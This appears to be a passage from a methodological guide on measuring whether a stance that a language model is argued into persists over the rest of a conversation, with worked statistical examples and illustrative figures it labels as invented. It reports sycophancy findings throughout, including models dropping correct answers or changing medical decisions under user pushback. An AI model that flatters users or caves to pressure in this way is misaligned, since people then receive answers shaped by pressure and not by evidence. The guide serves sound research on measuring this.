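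In the top row of the table, the second copy of the instructions always came right before the probe, even when the nominal distance was 100 messages. *ContextEcho* points out that the row's "far" score is therefore another measurement at distance zero.

### When the scale hides the decay

An average of 2.91 on a scale that ends at 3 makes a change hard to detect, because the reminder could have lost much of its strength and still produced top scores.

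A separate test in *ContextEcho* left more room for the same reminder to show an effect. The team asked Claude Sonnet 5 for output in exact formats, such as a data file with its fields in a fixed order. In a first attempt, the model passed 900 times out of 900 with or without the reminder, so the test could not show whether the reminder helped. The team then made the tasks harder and kept the four, out of nine, that the model passed between 30 and 90 percent of the time without the reminder.

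On these four, the model passed 82.1 percent of the time without a reminder, both near and far. With the reminder, it passed 95.0 percent at distance zero and 85.4 percent at the far distance. The reminder's effect fell from 12.9 points to 3.3, so the retained share, which is the effect at a given distance divided by the effect at distance zero, was about a quarter.

The comparison shows that the same 78 tokens can seem permanent on one measure and short-lived on another. It doesn't prove that the reminder's effect on stated preferences fades too. The reminder doesn't mention these formats, and the unit-conversion placebo helped just as much at distance zero before losing its whole benefit. Results also differed across the four tasks, and on one of them the reminder's benefit grew with distance.

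A yes-or-no probe has the same weakness near 0 and 100 percent, where a large loss in log odds barely moves the percentage.

A stance researcher can screen for this in a pilot, as *ContextEcho* did with its formats. If the case for library fines moves the rating from 20 to 100, the researcher can drop one of the three reasons or choose a topic on which the model is harder to move. An immediate rating of 60 to 80 leaves room for the effect to visibly shrink or grow. The researcher has to choose before testing at later distances, because selecting topics by how well the effect persists would bias the results toward persistence.

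### More argument or more text

A persistence curve keeps the arguments fixed and varies what follows them. Many studies of long conversations instead add persuasion as the conversation grows, so dose and length rise together. This is true of Temkit's flat curve from 5 to 50 turns and of the length tests by Geng and colleagues.

In one of those tests, a model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 over 2 to 10 rounds. The target models' stated beliefs shifted in the early rounds and then levelled off, while their choices of action kept changing. Each round added new arguments, more length and another of the target model's own replies, and any of these could explain why the actions kept changing. Stated beliefs may have levelled off because later arguments had no effect, or because their effect offset some loss caused by the added length.

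In the other test, models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of a political text. More reading generally produced larger shifts with two conservative texts, while with two progressive texts a shift appeared early or not at all. But 80,000 tokens of *The Conservative Mind* contain far more conservative argument than 5,000 do. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include neutral text of equal length, so we can't tell how far 80,000 tokens of nonpolitical text would have moved the answers.

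The number of tokens is also a poor measure of dose. Grok 4 changed 15.7 percent of its political answers after *The Prince* and 51.0 percent after Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*. Length may explain some of the difference, since the study capped texts at 80,000 words but didn't make them equally long. But *The Prince* also has little relevance to modern policy questions such as rent control.

Geng and colleagues tried to separate the relevant content from the rest. For each survey topic, they found the 10, 50, 100 or 200 most closely related sentences in a text. They then either replaced those sentences with a redaction notice (the masking test) or gave the model only those sentences (the excerpt test). They found no consistent pattern and concluded that the shifts come mainly from the framing of the whole text.

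Grok 4's results on the conservative texts can also be read another way. Ten sentences alone changed 76.7 percent of its answers, and 200 sentences changed 90.0 percent. The rest of the text, with those 200 sentences masked, also changed 90.0 percent. Either part was therefore enough, and Grok 4 did not need a long input to change its answers. Masking also did little to lower the dose. If a sentence averages 20 words, 200 sentences are 4,000 words, or 5 percent of a text at the cap. Ten topics and three texts give only thirty answers, so each answer accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

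None of these experiments had a later probe, so they can't show how long a shift lasts. In the reading test, even the distance from the slanted text to the immediate probe is a little unclear, because the model had to summarise the passages that best captured the spirit of the text. If that summary stayed in the context, it was the slanted text nearest the probe, whether the model had read 5,000 tokens or 80,000.

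To separate dose from length, the researcher has to vary each while holding the other fixed. The table shows a minimal version of this design, with invented stance effects. The filler comes before the arguments, which always end right before the probe.

| | Total of 8,000 tokens | Total of 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **800 tokens of argument** | 40 points | 30 points |
| **3,200 tokens of argument** | 55 points | 50 points |

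Researchers who increased dose and length together would compare only the top left cell with the bottom right one. They would see the effect rise from 40 to 50 points and might conclude that longer conversations are more persuasive. But in each row, where the dose is fixed, the longer conversation has the smaller effect. Arguments make up 10 percent of the text in both the top left and bottom right cells, so the effect would be the same in both if it depended only on that share.

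The extra 2,400 tokens of argument can add new reasons or restate the same three, and these are different treatments. New reasons give the model more grounds to agree, while repetition gives it more copies of the same reasons to attend to. If repetition makes a stance last longer, that may only be because the argument is easier to retrieve from far back in the context. A study with room for a third row can include both.

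The researcher should then run the distance schedule at each dose. If a larger dose raises the uptake from 40 to 55 points, but the share remaining at each distance is the same as with the smaller dose, the larger dose made the stance stronger but not more durable.

### Early instructions and fading attention

Before these studies of persuasion, researchers had noticed that models stop following instructions given at the start of a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) traces one explanation to a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who found drift within eight rounds. Li's group suggested that attention to the system prompt decays as the conversation grows, which is the same as dilution. They also proposed reserving a minimum share of attention for the system prompt, however long the conversation becomes.

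Such a remedy could also test whether dilution is a sufficient explanation, since any drift that remained despite guaranteed attention would have to come partly from something else. Leins and colleagues describe two candidates from later work. One is that models cannot suppress competing signals as the conversation gets longer, which is closer to competition than to dilution. The other is sycophancy, because training rewards agreeable answers and may draw a model away from any character who is not agreeable.

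Long dialogues run by Luz de Araujo and colleagues show how hard it is to separate dose from length. The system prompt told each model to play one of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 or the vampire Lestat. Over more than 100 rounds, the models gradually lost the character's knowledge, style and personality traits and came to resemble the same model with no character assigned. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two had fallen by 41 percent. One plausible explanation, according to Luz de Araujo's team, is that the character description became diluted.

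Length can't be the whole explanation. After the team controlled for token counts, the models still lost their characters faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when users interviewed them about themselves. The team suggests that practical tasks pull the model away from its role.

The model's own replies may be another reason. In an interview, a model playing HAL 9000 keeps talking as HAL 9000, so each reply adds a recent example of the character before the next question. When the user asks for a shortbread recipe, the reply may contain little of the character, and ordinary replies like this accumulate as the conversation continues. Even if the character description is equally far back in both conversations, the most recent text in the character's voice is farther back in the second. To test this, a researcher could script the replies to the practical tasks, once in character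 and once not, and keep everything else the same.

Leins and colleagues tested reminders in 1,200 conversations, in which four models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35 to 38 percent. A two-sentence reminder to follow the description in the system prompt, without repeating any of it, reduced drift by 22 to 27 percent, about two thirds as much. The team regards the advantage of the full text as tentative.

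A reminder without content resembles the probe that points back to the persuasive block. It can only help if the model can still use the original description, so the description was still usable at that distance. But the reminder may also have implied that the friend wanted to hear more about the symptoms. Neither version measures how much drift would remain if the description were always close. Each reminder was in the input for a single reply, so the scheduled versions had one in the input for only three of the student's fourteen replies.

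The largest reduction, 87 percent, came from instructions that a monitoring model wrote during the conversation. These listed the symptoms that the monitored model was showing too much or too little. This may be the most useful result for anyone who wants a stable character, but it helps little with the question of distance, because the instructions added new information.

### Checking that the arguments are still there

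A persistence curve can't be interpreted if the arguments are no longer in the input. The researcher should save the exact text of every request, count its tokens, and search it for the first and last sentences of the persuasive block. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that their longest conversations all fit within each model's context window.

Fitting a conversation in the context window is necessary, but it doesn't rule out position effects, which can change as the window fills. One conversation took up 96,000 tokens of a 131,000-token window, or 73 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's longest took up about 9 percent of its window. The two models may therefore have used the opening instructions differently, even though neither lost them.

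Compaction is harder to handle because it removes the arguments but may keep the stance. A summary that reads "The user argued for library fines and the assistant agreed" contains none of the three reasons. The summary also puts the stance at a new place in the input, so the distance measured before compaction no longer applies. The simplest solution is to turn compaction off. Otherwise, the researcher should read each summary, note whether it includes the stance or the arguments, and probe on forks just before and just after compaction.

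*ContextEcho* did this for 169 compactions in 57 sessions. Drift changed by an average of −0.03 points on a 0–3 scale, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.02. Both are within the preset margin of 0.08 for "no meaningful change". But individual compactions may still have done harm, and a general manner of speaking may survive a summary more easily than a particular argument.

The last check tests whether the model can still report the arguments. On a separate fork, the researcher asks which reasons the user gave for library fines and counts how many of the three appear in the answer. This shows more than the question about the Tuesday closing, which tests access to a single detail in the same turns. The researcher should also ask the question in the neutral twin, where the user gave no reasons and any that the model lists are guesses. The model could easily guess that other readers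 are waiting, but not the reason about the library that lost part of its stock.

The recall question needs its own fork because the answer restates the case for fines. If the stance probe came after that answer in the same conversation, the distance between the case for fines and the probe would be almost zero again.

If the model can't list the reasons, the result means the same as when it can't give the closing day. It suggests poor access to the earlier text if the model no longer supports fines, and that some other text carries the stance if it still does.

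A model that lists all three reasons but still opposes fines has not necessarily changed its stance, though this result is the easiest to misread that way. Only the recall question directs the model to the arguments; the stance probe leaves them unmentioned. A model may find a passage when asked for it and make little use of it otherwise, much as Llama-3.1-8B could recite the evidence in Du's experiments and still answer worse. Before reporting a change of stance, the researcher therefore needs to run one more fork, using the probe that points back to the discussion of fines.

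## Analysing the results, with a worked example

With a yes-or-no probe, each arrangement of arguments and filler gives two rates: how often the model endorses library fines after the arguments, and how often it does so after neutral text of the same length. The stance effect at distance d is the difference between the two in log-odds:

E(d) = logit(endorsement after persuasion) − logit(endorsement after the neutral replacement)

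Here logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. The retained share compares that effect with the effect at distance zero:

R(d) = E(d) / E(0)

If R(d) is 1, the arguments have as much influence when they are d tokens before the probe as when they are right before it. If R(d) is 0, the model gives the same answers whether or not the conversation contains the arguments.

### Why log-odds instead of percentage points

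A model that endorses fines 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1 in favour, so its log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. At 50 percent the log-odds are 0, and below that they are negative.

Near 0 and 100 percent, a large shift in log-odds changes the percentage very little. Going from 94 to 99 percent is a shift of 1.84 in log-odds, while going from 50 to 55 percent is a shift of only 0.20.

A count of changed answers also doesn't separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how strongly a suggestion moves it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using log-odds. The "gap" is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and the "push" is the part of that lead that the suggestion removes. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A push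 of 2 can therefore overturn an answer with a gap of 1.5 but not one with a gap of 3. Two models that give a user's claim the same weight can have very different flip rates, and a released model may look more resistant than its base model only because later training made it more certain.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, report that a user's mildly worded disagreement moved models about 40 percentage points more on moral questions where their own answers were split than on questions they always answered the same way. The percentage scale probably exaggerates this difference. A constant push of 2 in log-odds would take a model from 50 to 88 percent, a gain of 38 points, but from 2 to only 13 percent, a gain of 11.

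Log-odds also have problems. If all ten answers on a topic endorse fines, the odds are 10 to 0 and the logarithm doesn't exist, so the analyst needs what *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions* calls a continuity correction. A common one adds half an answer to each count. Ten out of ten then gives 3.04 and twenty out of twenty gives 3.71, so the result depends partly on how many answers the researcher collected.

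Averaging over topics before converting to log-odds also distorts the effect. Suppose the arguments add 2 to the log-odds of endorsement on each of two topics, taking one from 10 to 45 percent and the other from 90 to 98.5 percent. The average endorsement rises from 50 to 72 percent, a shift of only 0.93 in log-odds. A logistic regression with a separate starting level for each topic avoids this distortion and also works better for topics where every answer agrees.

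A model can be biased toward or against answering "yes", whatever the question is. Huang and Zhang therefore ask each question in two opposite forms and add the two "yes" rates. For a consistent model the sum would be 100 percent, and a higher or lower sum shows a preference for one word. Pressure from the user shifted the models toward "no". Researchers studying persistence can ask half the time whether libraries should charge late fines and half the time whether they should waive them, then average the rates of support for fines across the two forms.

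### The worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. They treat the topics as alike so that the arithmetic stays visible.

| Arrangement | After persuasion | After neutral text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 80% | 30% | 2.23 |
| 16,000 tokens of filler after the block | 55% | 40% | 0.61 |
| 16,000 tokens of filler before the block | 78% | 38% | 1.76 |

Without filler, the arguments raise the odds of endorsing fines from 3:7 to 4:1, a factor of 9.3, which has a natural logarithm of 2.23. With the filler after the block, they raise the odds by a factor of 1.84, which has a natural logarithm of 0.61. The retained share is therefore 0.61 / 2.23, or 27 percent.

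A researcher who ran the neutral condition only once, without filler, would have compared 55 percent with 30 percent and reported a retained share of 47 percent. They would have attributed the whole 25-point difference to the arguments, although 10 of those points came from the filler.

The effect falls from 2.23 to 0.61, a total loss of 1.63 (losses are calculated before rounding). The third arrangement separates this loss into two parts. When the conversation grows by 16,000 tokens but the arguments stay right before the probe, the effect falls from 2.23 to 1.76, a loss of 0.48. When the same arguments move to the start of the same long conversation, the effect falls further, to 0.61, a loss of 1.15. About 29 percent of the total loss therefore comes with added length alone, and 71 percent comes with the move.

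The 1.15 may include an effect of position as well as distance from the probe, because the same move cuts the block's distance from the start from 16,000 tokens to 0 and its depth from 1 to 0. If text at the start has more influence on the model, distance might have caused a loss of 1.5 and the new position a gain of 0.35. If text at the start has less influence in an input of this size, distance might have caused a loss of less than 1.15. Testing the block in middle positions helps to choose between these explanations, but the effects can't be fully separated because L = a + m + d. The 0.48 may also include an effect of position as well as dilution, since adding text before the block moves it away from the start.

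Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always gives its most likely answer, would invalidate this analysis. For a one-word answer, a rate above 50 percent becomes 100 and a rate below 50 becomes 0. The 80 and 30 percent in the first row would become 100 and 0, as would the 55 and 40 percent in the second, so the stance would seem not to have faded at all. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because of this rounding. It is better to read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, if the interface allows it and the model answers without writing out its reasoning first. The two options should then begin with different tokens because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a next-token measure is unreliable when two answers start alike.

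### A benchmark for plain access

To see how much of the loss could come from poor access, the researcher can replace the persuasive block with one of the same length that contains an arbitrary convention. In this block, the user mentions that this library marks overdue books with blue stickers. The researcher later asks the model whether an overdue book should get a blue sticker or a red one. The user's remark is the only basis for choosing blue.

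Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model answers "blue" 90 percent of the time when the convention comes immediately before the probe and 60 percent when 16,000 tokens of filler separate them. In the control conversations, which never mention stickers, the figure is 10 percent at both distances. The effect, measured as a difference in log-odds from the control, falls from 4.39 to 2.60, so the retained share is 59 percent.

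The percentages aren't enough to show that stances fade faster than plain information, even though the stance kept 27 percent of its effect and the convention kept 59 percent. The convention started with nearly twice the effect and lost slightly more in absolute terms, 1.79 in log-odds compared with 1.63 for the stance.

Memory researchers have argued for decades over how to compare forgetting between groups with different starting levels. According to *Measuring forgetting*, a review of studies on unusually fast long-term forgetting, Slamecka and McElree had people study lists of words and sentences either once or three times. Extra study raised the starting level but had little effect on forgetting over the next five days, and they concluded that such groups could be compared. Loftus objected by analogy with radioactive decay, in which a large lump of a substance loses more grams per day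 than a small one even though both decay at the same rate. In *To-be-forgotten information shows more relative forgetting over time than to-be-remembered information*, absolute and relative measures led to different conclusions about the same recall data.

The choice of scale can create the disagreement by itself. *Discourse on measurement* shows how two groups whose memories weaken by the same amount can seem to forget at different speeds once the researcher measures recall rates. So whether a stance "fades faster" than a convention depends on how fading works:

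- If distance removes a fixed proportion of the log-odds effect, the stance faded faster, with 27 percent left against 59.
- If distance subtracts a fixed amount, the two faded about equally.
- If the model either uses a passage fully or ignores it in each run, percentages are the right scale. The model would then be using the convention in about 62 percent of runs and the arguments in about 40 percent, so the stance still does worse.

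Testing a weaker convention can help to decide. Suppose the user says only that the stickers "might be blue", and this raises the "blue" rate from 10 to 51 percent right before the probe. That is an effect of 2.24 in log-odds, about the same as that of the arguments. After 16,000 tokens of filler, the rate should be 29 percent if the effect shrinks by a fixed proportion, 15 percent if it shrinks by a fixed amount, and 36 percent if the model uses the convention either fully or not at all. At 15 percent, the convention would have kept only a fifth of its effect, less than the stance, so the results would no longer be evidence of stance-specific fading. At 29 or 36 percent, the convention would still have kept more of its effect than the stance, even though the two effects started out about equal.

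Even then, the two blocks differ in more than their subject. A model can follow the convention by copying one word, but it has to weigh the arguments against what it learned in training. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) suggests how powerful copying can be. A single wrong answer inserted without any speaker moved the model 91.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent when it came from one named speaker. With six insertions, the rate fell to 74.7 percent without speakers and rose to 62.7 percent with separate speakers. The researcher should therefore make "blue" appear as often in its block as "charge fines" does in the other, and match the blocks' length.

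### Pointing back to the passage

The researcher can also begin the probe with a neutral pointer to the earlier discussion: "Earlier in this conversation we discussed public libraries. Taking that discussion into account, should public libraries charge fines for late books?" This wording is true in both conditions, because the neutral block is about the history of the library building. A pointer that mentioned "my arguments for fines" would make no sense in the neutral conversation and would show the model which answer the user wants.

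Suppose that, at the far distance, the pointer raises endorsement from 55 to 75 percent after persuasion and from 40 to 42 percent after neutral text. The effect then grows from 0.61 to 1.42. Most of the arguments' influence was therefore still available, but the model made little use of it without the pointer.

If the pointer had also raised the neutral figure to 62 percent, the effect would still be 0.61, and the hint alone could explain the whole rise from 55 to 75 percent.

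The distance-zero condition also needs the pointer, which may strengthen the arguments a little there. If the effect at distance zero is 2.27 with the pointer, the retained share is 1.42 / 2.27, or 63 percent. Asking the sticker question with a similar pointer would show whether the reminder helps the stance more than it helps plain information.

If the pointer doesn't restore the effect and the model can still list the user's reasons when asked, poor access is a weak explanation. The model can retrieve the reasons but gives them less weight than it did when they were recent.

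### Chance flips

Random variation can fill both the "persisted" and the "faded" category without any persuasion.

Suppose a model answers A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, independently at each of three probes. "Persisted" covers the orders A-B-B (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.6 percent) and B-A-A (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 14.4 percent), which total 24 percent. "Faded" covers A-B-A (14.4 percent) and B-A-B (9.6 percent), which also total 24 percent. A reader could mistakenly conclude that persuasion works on almost half of the topics and lasts on half of those.

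For any probability p of answering B, both totals equal p(1 − p), so independent noise can put at most 25 percent in either category. Jeong and colleagues found 51.5 percent "persisted" for GPT-4.1 nano without a persuasive tactic, which is too high for this kind of noise alone, so something in the procedure was probably moving the answers. In their related experiments on later tasks, even the neutral condition asks the agent to commit to the target stance in its own words, and a step like that could move answers without any argument.

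Noise can also look like lasting change. Real models tend to repeat an answer that is already in the transcript, as Huang and Zhang found when they replayed conversations with the user's objection deleted. Suppose the same 40-percent model repeats its previous answer half the time and otherwise answers afresh. Even though nobody argues for anything, 18 percent of conversations then count as persisted and 6 percent as faded, so the change appears to last in three quarters of the "persuaded" conversations.

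*Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of nine models used as judges, measured how often their verdicts change for no good reason. Asking again, adding a random string to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments changed 2 to 9 percent of verdicts on average, depending on the model. The first turn of scripted pushback changed 32 percent of GPT-5's verdicts, far above that range. It changed 7 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, only slightly more than changed without pushback.

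The remedy is to sample many answers in each arrangement and compare the rates with those in the neutral twin, without judging whether any single conversation "persisted". Testing the analysis on data with no true effect is also worthwhile. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, drew two samples from each unchanged model and compared them as if one had drifted. Of forty such comparisons on one set of questions, two had a 95 percent interval that excluded zero, the number expected by chance. For persistence, the researcher can split the neutral conversations at random, label half of them "persuaded" and run the full analysis, in which any effect that appears is an error in the method.

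### Selection on uptake

Keeping only the conversations in which the model switched to B, then measuring how often it still says B later, produces false decay.

Suppose the arguments raise endorsement of B to 80 percent, and it stays there at every later distance. If we keep only the conversations that answered B right after the arguments, the starting figure becomes 100 percent by definition. On separate forks, 80 percent of those conversations give B at the later probe, so a fifth of the stances seem to have faded. For the model that answers B 40 percent of the time whatever the user argues, the apparent loss is 60 percent.

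Huang and Zhang show that this pull can be strong. They inserted into the transcript an answer that the model gave in only a minority of runs, then had the user assert the opposite. In nine of ten models, the user's line made the model abandon the inserted answer 32 to 77 percentage points more often than without it, almost regardless of what the line said. They conclude that in such flips, models are mostly returning to their usual answers. An answer that a model was persuaded to give is often unusual for that model, so this return may be enough to explain why the answer disappears.

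Selecting topics causes a milder version of the problem. If the researcher tries a hundred topics and keeps the forty with the largest uptake, some of them made the list by luck. Their measured E(0) is too high, and every retained share calculated from it is too low. Kaplan chose one dimension of behaviour to study further after a small preliminary run showed a drop of about 18 points. With new questions, the drop was 12 points. The researcher can still use a pilot to select topics, as long as they then measure E(0) in fresh conversations.

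### Topics, repeats and interactions

Ten answers about library fines are all affected by the peculiarities of that topic, so they provide less evidence about persuasion than ten independent answers would. If each topic contributes m observations whose correlation is ρ, the variance of the overall mean is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent observations. Temkit had 8,387 scores from 63 test items, about 133 per item, and the correlation between scores from the same item was only 0.066. This made the variance 9.7 times as large, so the scores carried about as much information as 870 independent ones.

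If each figure in the worked example came from 400 independent answers, the 95 percent interval around the 27 percent retained share would run from about 14 to 40 percent. If those 400 answers carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the interval would run from about 1 to 53 percent, which is consistent with losing nearly all of the effect or keeping half of it.

Repeating each question reduces variance only up to a point. In an example by Miller, going from one answer per question to four halves the variance, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Beyond about four answers, adding a new topic usually improves precision more than adding another answer on an old one. Running every topic in every arrangement also improves precision, because the analyst can compare each topic with itself across arrangements.

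Resampling whole topics, as Kaplan does with whole questions, is a simple way to get a reliable interval for the retained share. A program draws forty topics at random from the original forty, allowing repeats, and recalculates E(0), E(d) and the retained share. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95 percent of the retained shares is the interval. It covers the uncertainty in both effects, and it rightly becomes very wide when E(0) is close to zero. A mixed-effects regression, which gives each topic its own starting level, serves a similar purpose but makes more assumptions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing it with the clustered calculation, because the regression assumes that answers are equally alike within every group.

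For the three arrangements in the worked example, the regression is

logit(endorsement) = t + β₁P + β₂A + β₃D + β₄PA + β₅PD

where t is the topic's starting level, P is 1 after persuasion and 0 after neutral text, and A and D are the amounts of filler before and after the block in units of 16,000 tokens. The figures give β₁ = 2.23, β₂ = 0.36, β₃ = 0.44, β₄ = −0.48 and β₅ = −1.63. The coefficient β₃ measures how filler after the block moves answers whether or not anyone has argued for fines. Fading of the stance appears only in β₅, the interaction between persuasion and distance. A study with middle placements can add an interaction between persuasion and depth, with a squared term so that the curve can dip. Topics may also differ in how fast their effects fade, and the regression should allow for that.

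Some studies skip the interaction and test each distance separately. With 80 independent answers per condition, an effect of 0.61 has an interval from −0.02 to 1.23 and is not significant, while the effect of 2.23 at distance zero is clearly significant. This doesn't show that the effect has vanished, because the same interval is compatible with a retained share of more than half.

### Showing that nothing faded

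A decline that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the stance lasted. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which covers claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, recommends an equivalence test instead. The researcher sets a margin in advance, based on how large a difference would matter, then runs two one-sided tests to check that the true difference is within the margin in both directions. This is equivalent to checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference fits inside the margin.

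Suppose the researcher decides that losing a fifth of an effect of 2.23 would matter, which sets the margin at ±0.45. The measured change is −0.10. With a standard error of 0.40, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.76 to 0.56, which extends beyond the margin, so the researcher can't claim that the stance lasted. With a standard error of 0.15, the interval runs from −0.35 to 0.15, which is within the margin, so the researcher can claim that the stance lasted over the distance tested.

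A result also holds only for the settings of the test. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of which was harmful. With written reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest hardly differed from those of a model trained on good advice. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. That experiment changed the model's weights rather than the conversation, but a stance adopted during a conversation could also show up in one mode and not the other. A claim that a stance lasted or faded should therefore state whether reasoning was on or off.

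### What a result allows a researcher to claim

The table assumes forked probes, a neutral twin for every arrangement and intervals based on topics.

| Result | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Answers move with distance, equally in the neutral twin | Conversation changes the model's answers; no evidence of persuasion |
| Effect falls with filler after the block; no other placement tested | The arguments have less influence later in this kind of conversation, for unknown reasons |
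| Effect falls as much with filler before the block | The loss comes with a longer input, without any sign that time since the arguments matters |
| Effect falls, and a convention with similar uptake falls as much | The model makes less use of earlier text; no sign of fading specific to the stance |
| Effect falls, and a neutral pointer restores it | The arguments stayed usable, but the model made little use of them unprompted |
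| Effect falls more than the matched convention, the pointer doesn't restore it, and recall is intact | The stance faded beyond what poor access explains, for these topics and fillers |
| Effect passes the equivalence test, and the convention holds too | The stance lasted over these distances, which were too easy to reveal adoption |
| Effect passes the equivalence test while the matched convention fades | The stance outlasted access to comparable text, which supports adoption if no later text repeats it |
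| The interval includes both large loss and none | No claim about persistence |

Published studies often use "persistence" for something none of these rows covers. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o first made a correct medical decision and then faced the same pressure for ten turns. Plain disagreement changed the most decisions, 22.7 percent, but its "persistence ratio" was only 1.16. Naming a particular wrong answer changed fewer decisions but had a ratio of 5.79. Because the pressure was repeated every turn, the latest copy was always next to the model's answer. The ratios therefore measure how steadily the model gave in while the pressure continued, and can't show what would have happened once it stopped. The first change also tended to come around turns 4 to 6, leaving only a few turns in which a new answer could last.

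A reader can check a persistence claim with a few questions:

- Did the persuasion stop before the researchers began measuring distance?
- Were the arguments still in the input at the last probe, and did earlier answers stay out of it?
- Did a neutral conversation of the same length and shape run at every distance?
- Did the researchers also put the filler before the arguments?
- Does the result include all the conversations, or only those in which the model first changed its mind?
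- How many topics are behind the figure, and does the interval treat them as the independent units?
- If the claim is that nothing faded, how large a loss could the study have missed, and did the model's use of other text from the same place decline?
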